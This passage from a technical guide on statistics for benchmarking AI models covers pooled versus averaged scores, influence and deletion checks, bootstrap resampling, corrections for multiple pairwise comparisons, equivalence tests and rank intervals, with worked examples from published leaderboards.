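For the ten documents, the effective number is 1,000,000 / 676,000, or about 1.5. It also equals n / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. Shaik and colleagues' 120 queries would have an effective number of 96 if the standard deviation of their claim counts were half the mean, and 60 if it equaled the mean.

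The assumption of equal variances is a little pessimistic, because a score based on 820 units contains less random noise than one based on 20. If the documents' underlying scores have a standard deviation of τ, and each unit adds independent noise with variance s², then

Var(R) = τ² / (effective number) + s² / Σm

With τ = 0.1 and units that are right about 85% of the time, the standard error of R is 0.083. The second term alone would make it 0.011, the figure an evaluator would get by treating the 1,000 units as independent. Making the large document longer would reduce only this second, smaller term.

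### Influence and deletion

Size alone doesn't decide a comparison, since both models may do equally well on the largest instance. The influence of an instance on a pooled score combines its size with how unusual its score is:

influence = m(r − R) / Σm

When comparing two models, the paired difference d on that instance replaces r, and the pooled difference D replaces R. The large document's influence on A's lead is 0.82 × (0.05 − 0.005) = 0.037. Each of the nine small documents has an influence of −0.004, so the influences of all ten documents sum to zero, up to rounding.

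Influence is a first-order approximation of what happens when the instance is deleted. The exact change follows from dividing by the share of the total that remains:

D − D(without the instance) = influence / (1 − m/Σm)

For the large document this is 0.037/0.18 = 0.205, so deleting it turns A's lead of 0.005 into a deficit of 0.20. Using the influence alone would give a deficit of only 0.03. The approximation is good for an instance with 1% of the weight and poor for one with 82%, so recomputing the score after every deletion is safer. For F1 and BLEU, where an instance's weight differs between the two models, recomputing is also simpler than adapting the formulas.

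The twelve instances from the earlier sections have equal weight, so their effective number is 12 and the concentration checks show no concentration. But deleting instance 12 changes the mean difference from −0.02 to +0.06, which puts A ahead instead of B. Deleting any one of the other eleven leaves B ahead.

Deleting one instance at a time can miss a pair that matters. For example, if A leads by 45 units in total and gains 30 units on each of two long reports, deleting either one leaves A ahead by 15, but deleting both puts it behind by 15. Trying every set of k instances quickly becomes impractical, but it isn't necessary for a pooled score in which both models have the same m, because the sign of the lead depends only on the sum of c_A − c_B. An evaluator can remove A's lead with the fewest possible deletions by deleting instances in descending order of c_A − c_B until the lead is gone.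 The same procedure works for a mean paired difference.

### Pooled against instance-averaged rankings

Computing both scores for every model shows whether the choice of weights changes the ranking. *Gate AI* reports both and treats a large gap between them as a reason to look at individual sources.

The same question arises when categories differ in size. *GENEB* (2026) ranks 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, one of which has 30 tasks. Weighting tasks equally and weighting categories equally gave rankings with a correlation of 0.988, and the average score changed by only 0.009. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how foods taste, found a correlation of 0.881 among twelve models, with the same model first either way. Swapping two models four places apart in an otherwise unchanged ranking of twelve would give about the same correlation. An evaluator who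 wants to claim that A beats B should therefore check that pair rather than rely on the correlation across the whole table.

Cavalin and colleagues report a much larger disagreement. Across 492 sets of machine translations, whole-corpus BLEU had a correlation of only 0.48 with the average of sentence scores. They conclude that pooling isn't statistically robust, but another of their results suggests a mistake in the calculation. They also computed whole-corpus BLEU on 1,000 sentences drawn at random from each set, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. This average should be close to ordinary whole-corpus BLEU, because 1,000 random sentences have nearly the same mix of lengths and matches as the full set. But over all systems, the resampled version averaged 0.43 and the ordinary one 0.29. This discrepancy makes the correlations poor evidence about pooling, though the paper's derivation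 of the weights is sound.

Weighting categories equally also has a drawback, because the tasks in the smallest category often decide the score. *AlphaEval* (2026) gives each of six occupational domains the same weight, on the principle that an agent ready for production must be competent in all of them. The human resources domain has 11 tasks and the procurement and operations domain has 23, so one human resources task has about twice the influence of one procurement and operations task.

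### Trimmed and interquartile means

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. The interquartile mean is a trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the values at each end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends it for summarising agents' scores over many games and training runs, as a compromise between the mean, which one extreme value can move, and the median, which ignores most of the information in the scores.

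A large gap between the mean and the interquartile mean shows that extreme values are affecting the mean. On 55 Atari games, two agents had mean scores far above their interquartile means. Both scored more than 50 times the human level on one game, *James Bond*, which added at least 0.9 to each agent's mean. For the twelve instances, the interquartile mean of the paired differences is 0.055 and the ordinary mean is −0.02, so the largest and smallest differences determine which model leads.

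An evaluator should trim the paired differences, because trimming each model's scores separately drops different instances for the two models. It also makes sense to compare the result with the instance average, because an interquartile mean of per-document scores ignores document size. Its difference from a pooled score therefore reflects both the trimming and the change of weights.

Trimming is harder to defend as a replacement for the mean. In *SUN* (2026), a study of how agents explore, one method ranks second by interquartile mean and fifth by median on one measure. The method fails completely on some runs of the two hardest mazes, and trimming removes those runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar problem with DQN, a standard learning algorithm. In a simulated moon landing, some DQN agents flew off and collected enormous penalties, and dropping them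 would hide a real weakness of the algorithm. *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026) generally favours the median for summarising simulations with extreme outliers, but notes that robust estimators may not estimate the quantity of interest. Scores between 0 and 1 need trimming less than unbounded game scores do, because the bounds limit how far one instance can move an equally weighted mean.

### Resampling a ratio

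A bootstrap of a pooled score has to resample whole instances and recompute both sums each time. In the ten-document example, A's lead in a resample depends only on how many times the large document appears.

| Copies of the large document | Share of resamples | A's pooled lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | −0.200 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.028 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.037 |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 0.041 or more |

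The 95% percentile interval runs from −0.20 to 0.037. Two shortcuts would give wrong intervals. Drawing 1,000 single units would keep the large document's share between 80% and 84% in nearly every resample, so no resample would show the score without that document. Drawing whole documents but dividing by the original 1,000 units would give an interval from −0.04 to 0.095, because the denominator would no longer match the number of units drawn.

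A histogram of these resampled leads has two humps, one at −0.20 and another just above zero, which is a sign that the result depends on whether a resample includes one particular instance. No resample gives a lead near the middle of the interval, so a standard error or a "plus or minus" would describe the distribution badly. The interval is also unreliable because the evaluator has seen only one large document and can't tell how much A's lead varies between large documents.

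Xia's *Extended bootlier procedure for detection of outliers in univariate samples* develops a formal outlier test from the same observation, that some resamples contain the outlier and others don't. The method plots each resample's mean minus its trimmed mean, which removes much of the variation from ordinary values and makes the humps easier to see. A single hump is weaker evidence that there are no outliers than several humps are that there is one, because the humps merge when there are several large instances or the small ones vary a lot.

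### Why a signed-rank test can't confirm a pooled lead

The signed-rank test on per-instance scores doesn't use m. On the ten documents, the nine differences of −0.20 outrank the one of +0.05, so W⁺ is 1, W⁻ is 54 and the exact p-value is 0.004 in favour of B, even though A has the higher pooled score. The p-value would be the same whether the large document had 8,200 units or 20, although the pooled lead would change a great deal. A small p-value in favour of A would not support a claim about pooled scores either, because the test doesn't use them.

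Ranking the differences in units, c_A − c_B, takes document size into account but doesn't solve the problem. The large document's gain of 41 units gets the highest rank, 10, but the nine losses of four units have a rank sum of 45, so the test favours B, with p = 0.09. A paired t-test on the same differences matches the pooled claim, because when both models have the same m, the pooled difference is zero exactly when the mean of c_A − c_B is zero. It gives p = 0.91, which is appropriate for a five-unit lead that depends on one document. However, with only ten documents, the t-test's problems with skewness apply.

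A rank test can't confirm a lead in an equally weighted mean either, as the twelve instances showed. *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, from the documentation of the Python package evaluma, gives an example with whole datasets. Model A has the highest mean, 0.633 against 0.539 for model B, because its rivals nearly fail on two of the seven datasets, but it loses to B on the other five. A signed-rank test on the seven differences gives p = 0.94.

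### The smallest deletion that reverses a conclusion

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask what share of the data an analyst would have to remove to change a study's conclusion. For estimates more complicated than a mean, checking every subset is impossible. There are over a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, and at one second each the analysis would take more than 33 years. Their method approximates the answer:

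1. Give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the estimate changes as each weight changes. This is the observation's influence.
2. Sort the observations by influence.
3. Remove the ones that push hardest towards the current conclusion, until the predicted estimate crosses the threshold.
4. Repeat the full analysis without them.

The analyst observes any reversal directly in the last step, so it is certain. The method can still miss a smaller set that also reverses the result, or find no set when one exists.

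One of their examples is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Without one household, the estimate was 0.4, with a standard error of 3.19. Without 15 households, it was significantly positive at 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55. The first change of sign is unremarkable because the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero. The second result is more troubling because removing less than 0.1% of the sample turned no clear effect into a clear benefit.

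Broderick and colleagues stress that this kind of sensitivity differs from statistical uncertainty and can occur without outliers. A standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of removing the most favourable 1% does not. If paired differences are normally distributed, removing that 1% lowers their mean by about 0.027 standard deviations. On 10,000 instances this is 2.7 standard errors, so a lead with a z-score of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.012 would disappear, although nothing is wrong with the data. A sensitive result therefore isn't necessarily due to chance. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding such results, and suggest more care in applying them to somewhat different populations.

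Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, apply the method to rankings based on votes. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

Huang and colleagues take pairs of models on either side of a rank boundary, starting with the closest pairs. For each pair, they remove the most influential votes and refit the models' strengths. The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change the top model.

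| Votes | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI votes | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI votes | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing both votes moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. A vote's influence in a Bradley–Terry model depends on how surprising the result is, so a top model's loss to a very weak one has much more influence than its loss to a similarly ranked one. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, classified both votes as atypical.

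These results mostly show that the top two models were practically tied. Huang and colleagues find that sensitivity depends on the gap between the models' strengths. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert voters and carefully designed questions, but it also has only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been further apart. The more useful finding for evaluators is that confidence intervals don't always reveal this sensitivity. In some arenas, one model was alone in first place even after allowing for bootstrap intervals, yet removing a small share of votes moved it out of first place.

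Deleting whole tasks works just as well as deleting instances. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models on eleven tasks. TGTree, which reads text with markers for grammatical structure, averages 55.88%. Pause-2, which has meaningless filler tokens in place of the markers, averages 55.80%. When Wang and colleagues resampled the tasks 10,000 times, TGTree came first in 52% of resamples and Pause-2 in 42%. Without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, TGTree's share fell to 27% and Pause-2's rose to 67%.

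The average counts every task equally, so BoolQ has no extra weight. TGTree leads Pause-2 by 4.16 points on BoolQ, but its net lead summed over all eleven tasks is only 0.86 points, so removing BoolQ would put Pause-2 ahead. Removing any one of OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA or SocialIQA, on which TGTree leads by 1.4 to 1.8 points, would do the same. BoolQ is the most influential task, but there is no special reason to distrust it, and the two models seem about equally good on average.

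### When large instances deserve their weight

None of these checks proves that a pooled score is wrong. If a company pays people to check documents by the page, the mistake rate on an 820-page report matters more to it than the rate on a 20-page memo, and A would have saved it more corrections on these ten documents. The checks don't prove that the harmonic mean in SWE-fficiency is wrong either. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* calls it reasonable to penalise an agent for making code drastically slower, and objects only that readers can't tell whether a difference in rank reflects the whole benchmark or a few such failures.

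A large instance can be weighted correctly and still leave the evaluator with little information, because the estimand determines the weight, while the effective number of instances determines how precise the estimate is. If only these ten documents matter, A's five-unit lead is a fact. If they stand for future documents, the comparison depends mostly on one large document, and the next large one could easily favour B. Deleting the large document doesn't fix this, because the remaining nine represent a population without large documents. An evaluator can instead report the pooled result together with its sensitivity to that document: A leads by 0.846 to 0.841, one document holds 82% of the units, and B leads by 0.80 to 0.60 without it.

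Adding documents in the same proportions raises the effective number slowly. With 100 documents, ten of them large, it would be only about 15. It is better to draw documents with probability proportional to their size and take the unweighted mean of their scores. This mean still estimates the pooled score of the population, because large documents are drawn more often, and 100 independent draws have an effective number of 100.

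## Testing many pairs of models

The error rates in the previous sections are for a single comparison, but benchmark papers usually compare many models. *XREPOTEST* covers 14 models, which form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs. If all 14 were equally good, tests at the 5% level would produce 91 × 0.05 ≈ 4.6 false positives on average.

Unlike this average, the probability of at least one false positive depends on how the tests are related. With 91 independent tests, it would be 1 − 0.95⁹¹, or 99%. These tests aren't independent, because they all use the same instances and each model takes part in 13 of them. If the sample happens to suit model A, A looks too good in all 13. When the models' scores have equal variances and equal correlations, two differences that share a model, such as A − B and A − C, correlate at 0.5, however strongly the scores themselves correlate. The probability of at least one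 false positive is then about 79%. Because false positives tend to occur together, a study with at least one has 5.7 on average.

### What each correction controls

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If a study finds 40 significant pairs at a false discovery rate of 5%, we should expect about two of them to be false positives. Below, m is the number of tests and α is the target rate, usually 0.05.

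The **Bonferroni** correction rejects every hypothesis with p ≤ α/m, which is 0.00055 for 91 pairs. It controls the family-wise error rate regardless of how the tests are related.

**Holm's** method compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses, so it is the better choice for p-values.

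**Shaffer's** method also controls the family-wise error rate, but it takes into account how pairwise hypotheses logically constrain each other. With three models, if A and B have different means, C can't equal both, so at most one of the other two hypotheses can be true. After the first rejection, the threshold can therefore rise to α instead of α/2. With 14 models, one real difference leaves at most 78 true hypotheses (when 13 models are equal and one differs), so the second threshold is α/78 instead of α/90.

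The **Benjamini–Hochberg** method controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest j for which the jth smallest p-value is at most jα/m, then rejects the hypotheses with the j smallest p-values. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence, which tests of pairs that share models don't always have. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.1 for 91 tests.

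The table shows the thresholds for three p-values from the three pairs among three models.

| p-value | Holm | Shaffer | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0091 |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.0333 | 0.0182 |
| 0.040 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0273 |
| Rejected | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Holm's method stops at 0.030 and never tests 0.040, even though 0.040 is below the threshold for that p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg starts with the largest p-value, 0.040, and rejects all three null hypotheses because 0.040 is below 0.05.

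The false discovery rate applies to the full list of significant pairs. If a reader looks only at the pairs near the top of the ranking, where the gaps are small, the share of false positives among them can be well above 5%. An evaluator who wants to claim something specific, such as that model A is better than every other model, should control the family-wise error rate.

### Simultaneous intervals from shared resamples

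The methods above don't measure how the tests are related. The bootstrap can do so if each resample uses the same instance numbers for all 14 models:

1. Draw n instance numbers with replacement and recompute all 14 scores on those instances.
2. For each of the 91 pairs, divide the distance between the resampled and observed differences, |D̄\* − D̄|, by that pair's standard error.
3. Record the largest of the 91 results.
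4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values, c.
5. Give every pair the interval D̄ ± c · SE.

In 95% of resamples, all 91 differences are within c standard errors of their observed values. If the resamples behave like new benchmarks, all 91 intervals contain their true differences in about 95% of cases. These simultaneous intervals therefore remain valid for whichever pair a reader picks out. Drawing different instances for each pair would remove the correlation between the differences and make c too large.

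The intervals are only slightly narrower than Bonferroni's. For 14 equally correlated models on a large benchmark, c is about 3.35, compared with 3.46 for Bonferroni. The gain is larger when the models fall into families of similar models, because all the comparisons between two families then give nearly the same result.

A second advantage is that the method relies less on the extreme tail of the resamples. It needs only the 95th percentile of the maximum, and 500 of 10,000 resamples lie above that. A Bonferroni-corrected percentile interval needs the 0.027th percentile of each difference, and only about three of 10,000 resamples lie below that.

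The **Romano–Wolf** method applies the same idea to p-values. It declares a pair's observed difference significant if it is more than c standard errors from zero, then recomputes c from the remaining pairs. The new c is smaller, so more differences may be significant, and the method repeats until it finds no more. It approximately controls the family-wise error rate if the sample is large enough for the bootstrap to work.

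### Simulations with many systems

In *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) tested most of these corrections on simulated search engines. For each of 129 real systems and 50 queries, they fitted a curve giving the probability that the document at each position in the ranking is relevant. They then drew artificial rankings from these curves.

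In Otero and colleagues' first scenario, 3, 5 or 10 systems came from the same curves, so every null hypothesis was true. With 50 queries, the signed-rank test with Benjamini–Hochberg had a family-wise error rate of almost exactly 5%, and corrected t-tests had lower rates. In the second scenario, every system had different curves, and they counted how often each procedure found every pair significant. The signed-rank test with Benjamini–Hochberg had the most power of the corrected procedures, and they recommend it.

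The evidence does not fully support the recommendation. Systems drawn from the same curves are exchangeable, so the signed-rank test's assumption held by design, as in the single-pair simulations. The measure of power also favours Benjamini–Hochberg by definition, because the method rejects all m hypotheses exactly when the largest p-value is at most 5%, which is also when uncorrected tests reject them all. Its power in the second scenario therefore had to equal that of uncorrected tests.

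Most real comparisons mix true and false null hypotheses, but neither scenario does. The false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate when every null hypothesis is true, because every rejection is then false, and no false discovery is possible when none is true. Suppose 60 of 91 pairs clearly differ and 31 are equal. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold rises to about 61 × 0.05 / 91 = 0.034, which produces an average of about one false positive per study. The false discovery rate is only 1.7%, but the table of results will often contain at least one error.

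Otero and colleagues also used real results from 35 systems on 687 queries. They treated two systems as truly different if their averages over all queries differed by more than 0.05 percentage points, as they did for 590 of the 595 pairs. They then counted how many of these 590 differences each procedure detected with smaller samples of queries. A procedure that always rejected the null hypothesis would have detected all 590, so this experiment doesn't measure false positives either.

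### How many uncorrected results are false

Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, conclude that 40% to 50% of significant results from uncorrected tests in retrieval research are probably Type I errors. They compared all pairs of systems submitted to three TREC evaluations, with and without a correction, and counted how many significant results disappeared. With 25 queries from one evaluation, 1,927 of 2,775 pairs were significant without a correction, and 782 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

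A result that loses significance after a correction isn't necessarily false, because corrections also remove real differences. A much lower upper limit on the share of false positives can be calculated from the same data. If the t-test has an error rate of 5%, 2,775 pairs produce at most 139 false positives on average, even if the two systems in every pair are equal. That is 7% of the 1,927 significant results. For systems from the same research team, which tend to be more alike, the same calculation gives upper limits of 8% to 14% in the three evaluations.

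The effect of sample size also suggests that most of the results lost to the Bonferroni correction were real differences. In the largest evaluation, 26% of the significant results remained significant after correction with 25 queries, and 67% did with 125. More queries increase the power to detect real differences but don't make equal systems appear significantly different more often.

Significant results were much harder to reproduce among similar systems. Ferro and Sanderson split the queries at random and checked whether a significant result in one half was also significant, in the same direction, in the other. With 25 queries in each half and a corrected test, about 18% of results failed this check across all systems, but 93% failed among the systems of one team. Most AI developers compare versions of their own model, so their situation is closer to the second case. These failures show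 that such comparisons need many more instances. They don't show that 93% of the results were false, because low power explains at least part of the failures.

### The advice in evalstats

For p-values from 15 to 100 instances, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method. He also recommends Romano–Wolf as an alternative when there are at least 30 instances, because Romano–Wolf is unstable on smaller samples. For intervals, evalstats uses the Šidák correction, which gives each of m intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m). For 91 pairs, that is 99.94%, almost the same as with Bonferroni. The number of pairs grows quickly when evaluators also vary the prompt. In one of Arawjo's examples, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations, which form 780 pairs.

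Shaffer's method doesn't fit well with the signed-rank test that evalstats uses for graded scores. It assumes that if the null hypothesis holds for models A and B and for B and C, it also holds for A and C. This is true when the null hypothesis is that the means are equal, but the signed-rank test's null hypothesis is that the score differences are symmetric about zero. Suppose A − B is 0 on half of the instances, 0.2 on a quarter and −0.2 on a quarter, while B − C is 0.1 where A and B differ and −0.1 where they tie. Both differences are symmetric about zero, but A − C is −0.1 on three-quarters of the instances and 0.3 on the rest, which is not symmetric.

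On a large benchmark, the signed-rank test will reject the hypothesis for A and C. Shaffer's method then tests the other two hypotheses at 5% each, because it assumes at most one of them can be true. Both are true, so the family-wise error rate is nearly 10%. Holm's method would test them at 2.5% and keep the rate at 5%. Evaluators who use signed-rank tests should therefore choose Holm's method.

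### P-values too coarse to correct

With 1,000 random resamples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is above 0.05/91 = 0.00055. So neither Bonferroni nor Holm can reject any of the 91 hypotheses, even if one model scores 1 and another scores 0 on every instance.

At least 1,819 resamples are needed, and many more for a stable p-value. With 10,000, a p-value near the threshold depends on five or six extreme resamples and typically varies by about 40% between runs. With 100,000, it varies by about 13%.

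The exact signed-rank test has a similar limit. With ten instances, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Getting below 0.00055 requires at least 12 instances, and with exactly 12, one model has to win on all of them. Benjamini–Hochberg is less affected because its threshold rises with the number of small p-values. A p-value of 0.001 stays significant if at least two of the 91 pairs have p-values that low, and 0.002 stays significant if at least four do.

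The t-test has no smallest p-value, but its p-values become less accurate further out in the tail. With 1,000 instances and a skewness of 1, the probability in the heavier tail is about 11% above its nominal value at the usual 5% threshold and about 50% above it at 0.05/91, according to the Edgeworth correction. A sample large enough for a single t-test may therefore be too small for 91 t-tests with a Bonferroni correction.

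### Choosing pairs after seeing the ranking

An evaluator who looks at the ranking and then tests only the top model against the bottom one still has to correct for every pair they might have chosen. If all pairs have the same standard error, the largest gap is significant whenever any gap is. With 14 equally good models, this single test therefore gives a false positive 79% of the time, as often as testing all 91 pairs gives at least one. A team that only wants to know whether its new model beats its old one can avoid this correction by naming that pair in advance.

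Testing neighbours in the ranking is less likely to give false positives, because the ranking puts models with similar scores next to each other. With five equal models, Holm-corrected tests of the four neighbouring pairs would give a false positive in far fewer than 5% of studies. However, these tests don't compare models further apart, and two models two places apart may differ significantly even if neither differs significantly from the model between them.

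### Unreported models and prompts

A correction can only cover the comparisons the evaluator knows about. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a voting platform before one release and published the best. Suppose all 27 variants and a competitor's model are equally good, and all their scores correlate equally. The highest-scoring variant would then be significantly ahead of the competitor about 24% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single variant. The same happens when a team tries 27 prompts for its own model and reports the best one.

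Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried or how alike they were. Yang and Chen therefore assume different levels of correlation between the variants and calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each level. The more alike the variants are, the less the developer gains by choosing the best.

The relevant correlation is between the scores used to rank the models, and it can be much lower than the correlation across individual questions. In one family of fine-tuned models, correctness correlated at 0.90 across all questions, but the equally weighted average of two benchmark scores correlated at only 0.46, because most of its random variation came from the smaller benchmark, on which the models were less alike. When Yang and Chen resampled subjects instead of questions in the larger benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.92.

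Hidden selection is often a secondary problem. Of 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 failed a significance test even without correction for multiple comparisons. One of the other three would also fail after correction if the developer had tried as few as three variants.

### Cycles

Rank-based tests, unlike tests of means, can find that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Suppose a benchmark has 600 instances, 200 of each of the following types.

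| Type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Models A, B and C all have a mean score of 0.5. A scores 0.1 higher than B on 400 instances and 0.2 lower on 200. The signed-rank test gives larger differences higher ranks, so it favours B (p = 0.014). By the same calculation, it favours C over B and A over C. All three results remain significant after Holm's correction, but they form a cycle and so can't be used to rank the models.

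The sign test produces the opposite cycle, favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by 400 wins to 200. Both tests correctly detect that the differences aren't symmetric, but neither can show which model should rank first. A leaderboard that orders models by mean score shouldn't use rank-based tests to support that order.

### Non-significant differences and equivalence tests

Suppose three models score 0.73, 0.71 and 0.69, and each difference has a standard error of 0.0126. Neighbouring models don't differ significantly (p = 0.11 for each pair), but the first and third do (p = 0.0015). A non-significant difference therefore doesn't mean that two models are equal. If it did, the first model would equal the third. Gull and colleagues found the same pattern among 11 models. Most of the 55 pairs differed significantly after Holm's correction, but only three of the ten pairs among the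 top five models did, and only one model differed significantly from all the others.

To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. This requires a margin δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, which the evaluator should set before seeing the results. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. The evaluator usually runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against −δ and one against δ, and concludes that the models are equivalent if both tests are significant. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

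Two of the models above differ by 0.02, with a 90% interval from −0.001 to 0.041. The interval contains zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also extends beyond an equivalence margin of 0.03, so the models aren't shown to be equivalent. The benchmark is too small to show either a difference or equivalence. To claim that a whole group of models is equivalent, every pair has to pass the equivalence test. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because the claim fails if any pair fails.

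### The social-norms benchmark

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* compares language models' advice on dilemmas from a Danish radio programme with the advice of the programme's guests. It ranks five models by average agreement and compares the four neighbouring pairs using signed-rank tests with Holm's correction.

| Neighbouring pair | Mean difference (95% bootstrap interval) | Holm-adjusted p |
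|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small – Gemma 3 | 0.046 (0.037 to 0.055) | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Gemma 3 – GPT-5 | 0.001 (−0.008 to 0.009) | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 – Gemini 3 Flash | 0.005 (−0.004 to 0.015) | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash – Odin Large | 0.032 (0.022 to 0.042) | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The results support ranking Mistral Small first and Odin Large last among these five models. The paper doesn't test Mistral Small against the third, fourth and fifth models, but Mistral Small leads them by even more than it leads the second, and the standard errors should be similar. Correcting for all ten pairs instead of four wouldn't change either conclusion, since both p-values are tiny and both bootstrap intervals are far from zero.

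The dilemmas aren't fully independent, because the 3,023 dilemmas come from 347 episodes and the same guests answer every dilemma in an episode. This is unlikely to reverse the two clear results. With about 8.7 dilemmas per episode, the design effect can't be much above 8.7, and it would be that large only if every dilemma in an episode gave the same paired difference. Even then, Odin Large would be about 2.1 standard errors behind, though the difference would no longer be significant after Holm's correction.

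The paper finds no reliable order among the three middle models and calls them "statistically indistinguishable", but it tests only two of the three pairs. The intervals are more informative. They show that Gemma 3 and GPT-5 would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash would not, because the 90% interval for their difference extends to about 0.013. Both pairs would pass with a margin of 0.02, but the paper doesn't set a margin, and choosing one now would be another choice made after seeing the results.

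The paper also evaluated a sixth model, Mistral Large, but left it out of the tables of scores and tests. The tests therefore don't show that Mistral Small is the best of all the models evaluated. Adding the sixth model would also change which models are neighbours.

No correction deals with systematic errors in the scoring. Gemma 3 judges whether a model's suggestions match the guests' and is also one of the models being ranked, which the paper acknowledges could favour it. A bias of 0.01 would be enough to change the order of the middle three models, but not to explain Mistral Small's lead.

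### A confidence set for the best model

Many leaderboard readers only want to know which model is best, which requires fewer comparisons than ranking all of them. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) uses multiple comparisons with the best. For each model, it tests whether any other model is better, and it keeps the model in a set of candidates for the best unless another is significantly better. It resamples prompts for all models together, as in the simultaneous intervals above. This set contains the truly best model in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

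With 14 equally correlated models, the set of candidates for the best model excludes any model that is more than about 2.5 standard errors behind another. Comparing all 91 pairs raises the threshold to 3.35, so the set can exclude models that an all-pairs analysis would not separate from the leader.

On data modelled on six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, and the 95% sets contained between 8 and 35 models. Even when the top-ranked model is not the best, it may be nearly as good. If 35 models are within a fraction of a point of each other, almost any of them is nearly as good as the best. Reports should therefore include the estimated gaps between the models in the set.

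### Rank intervals

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, turn pairwise tests into an interval for each model's rank. With rank 1 as the best, the procedure for one model among 14 is:

1. Run one-sided tests of whether each of the other 13 models is better, and correct them with Holm's method at 2.5%.
2. Do the same for whether each of them is worse.
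3. Set the best possible rank to 1 plus the number of significantly better models.
4. Set the worst possible rank to 14 minus the number of significantly worse models.

If three models are significantly better and six are significantly worse, the interval runs from rank 4 to rank 8.

Each interval contains its model's true rank with at least 95% probability. But a reader who picks a model after looking at the intervals needs all of them to be right at once with that probability, so Holm's method has to cover all 182 one-sided tests together. The strictest threshold then falls from 0.025/13 = 0.0019 to 0.05/182 = 0.00027, and the intervals get wider.

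The width of the rank intervals also depends on the unit of analysis. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. Each model had only one possible rank when they treated every answer as independent. When they used subjects as the units, the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. They also tested whether the differences exceeded two percentage points, and the intervals overlapped whichever unit they used. This test shows which differences are reliably larger than two points, but it isn't an equivalence test, because models with overlapping intervals may still differ by more than that.

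Replacing the t-test with the signed-rank test changed the intervals only when subjects were the units. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest the signed-rank version for differences that aren't normal "or even symmetric". But they define true ranks by mean scores, and when differences are asymmetric, the signed-rank test can favour the model with the lower mean. The t-test version is therefore the safer default for a leaderboard of averages.

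A simpler method is to re-rank the models on each bootstrap resample and take the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that these intervals had an average coverage of 66% in simulations where some models were tied, compared with 98% for intervals based on Holm's method. Part of the gap comes from a strict definition of coverage, which requires the interval for each of ten tied models, for example, to include all ten ranks. But the bootstrap also has a weakness, because the resampled scores centre on the observed scores and so reproduce chance differences between models.

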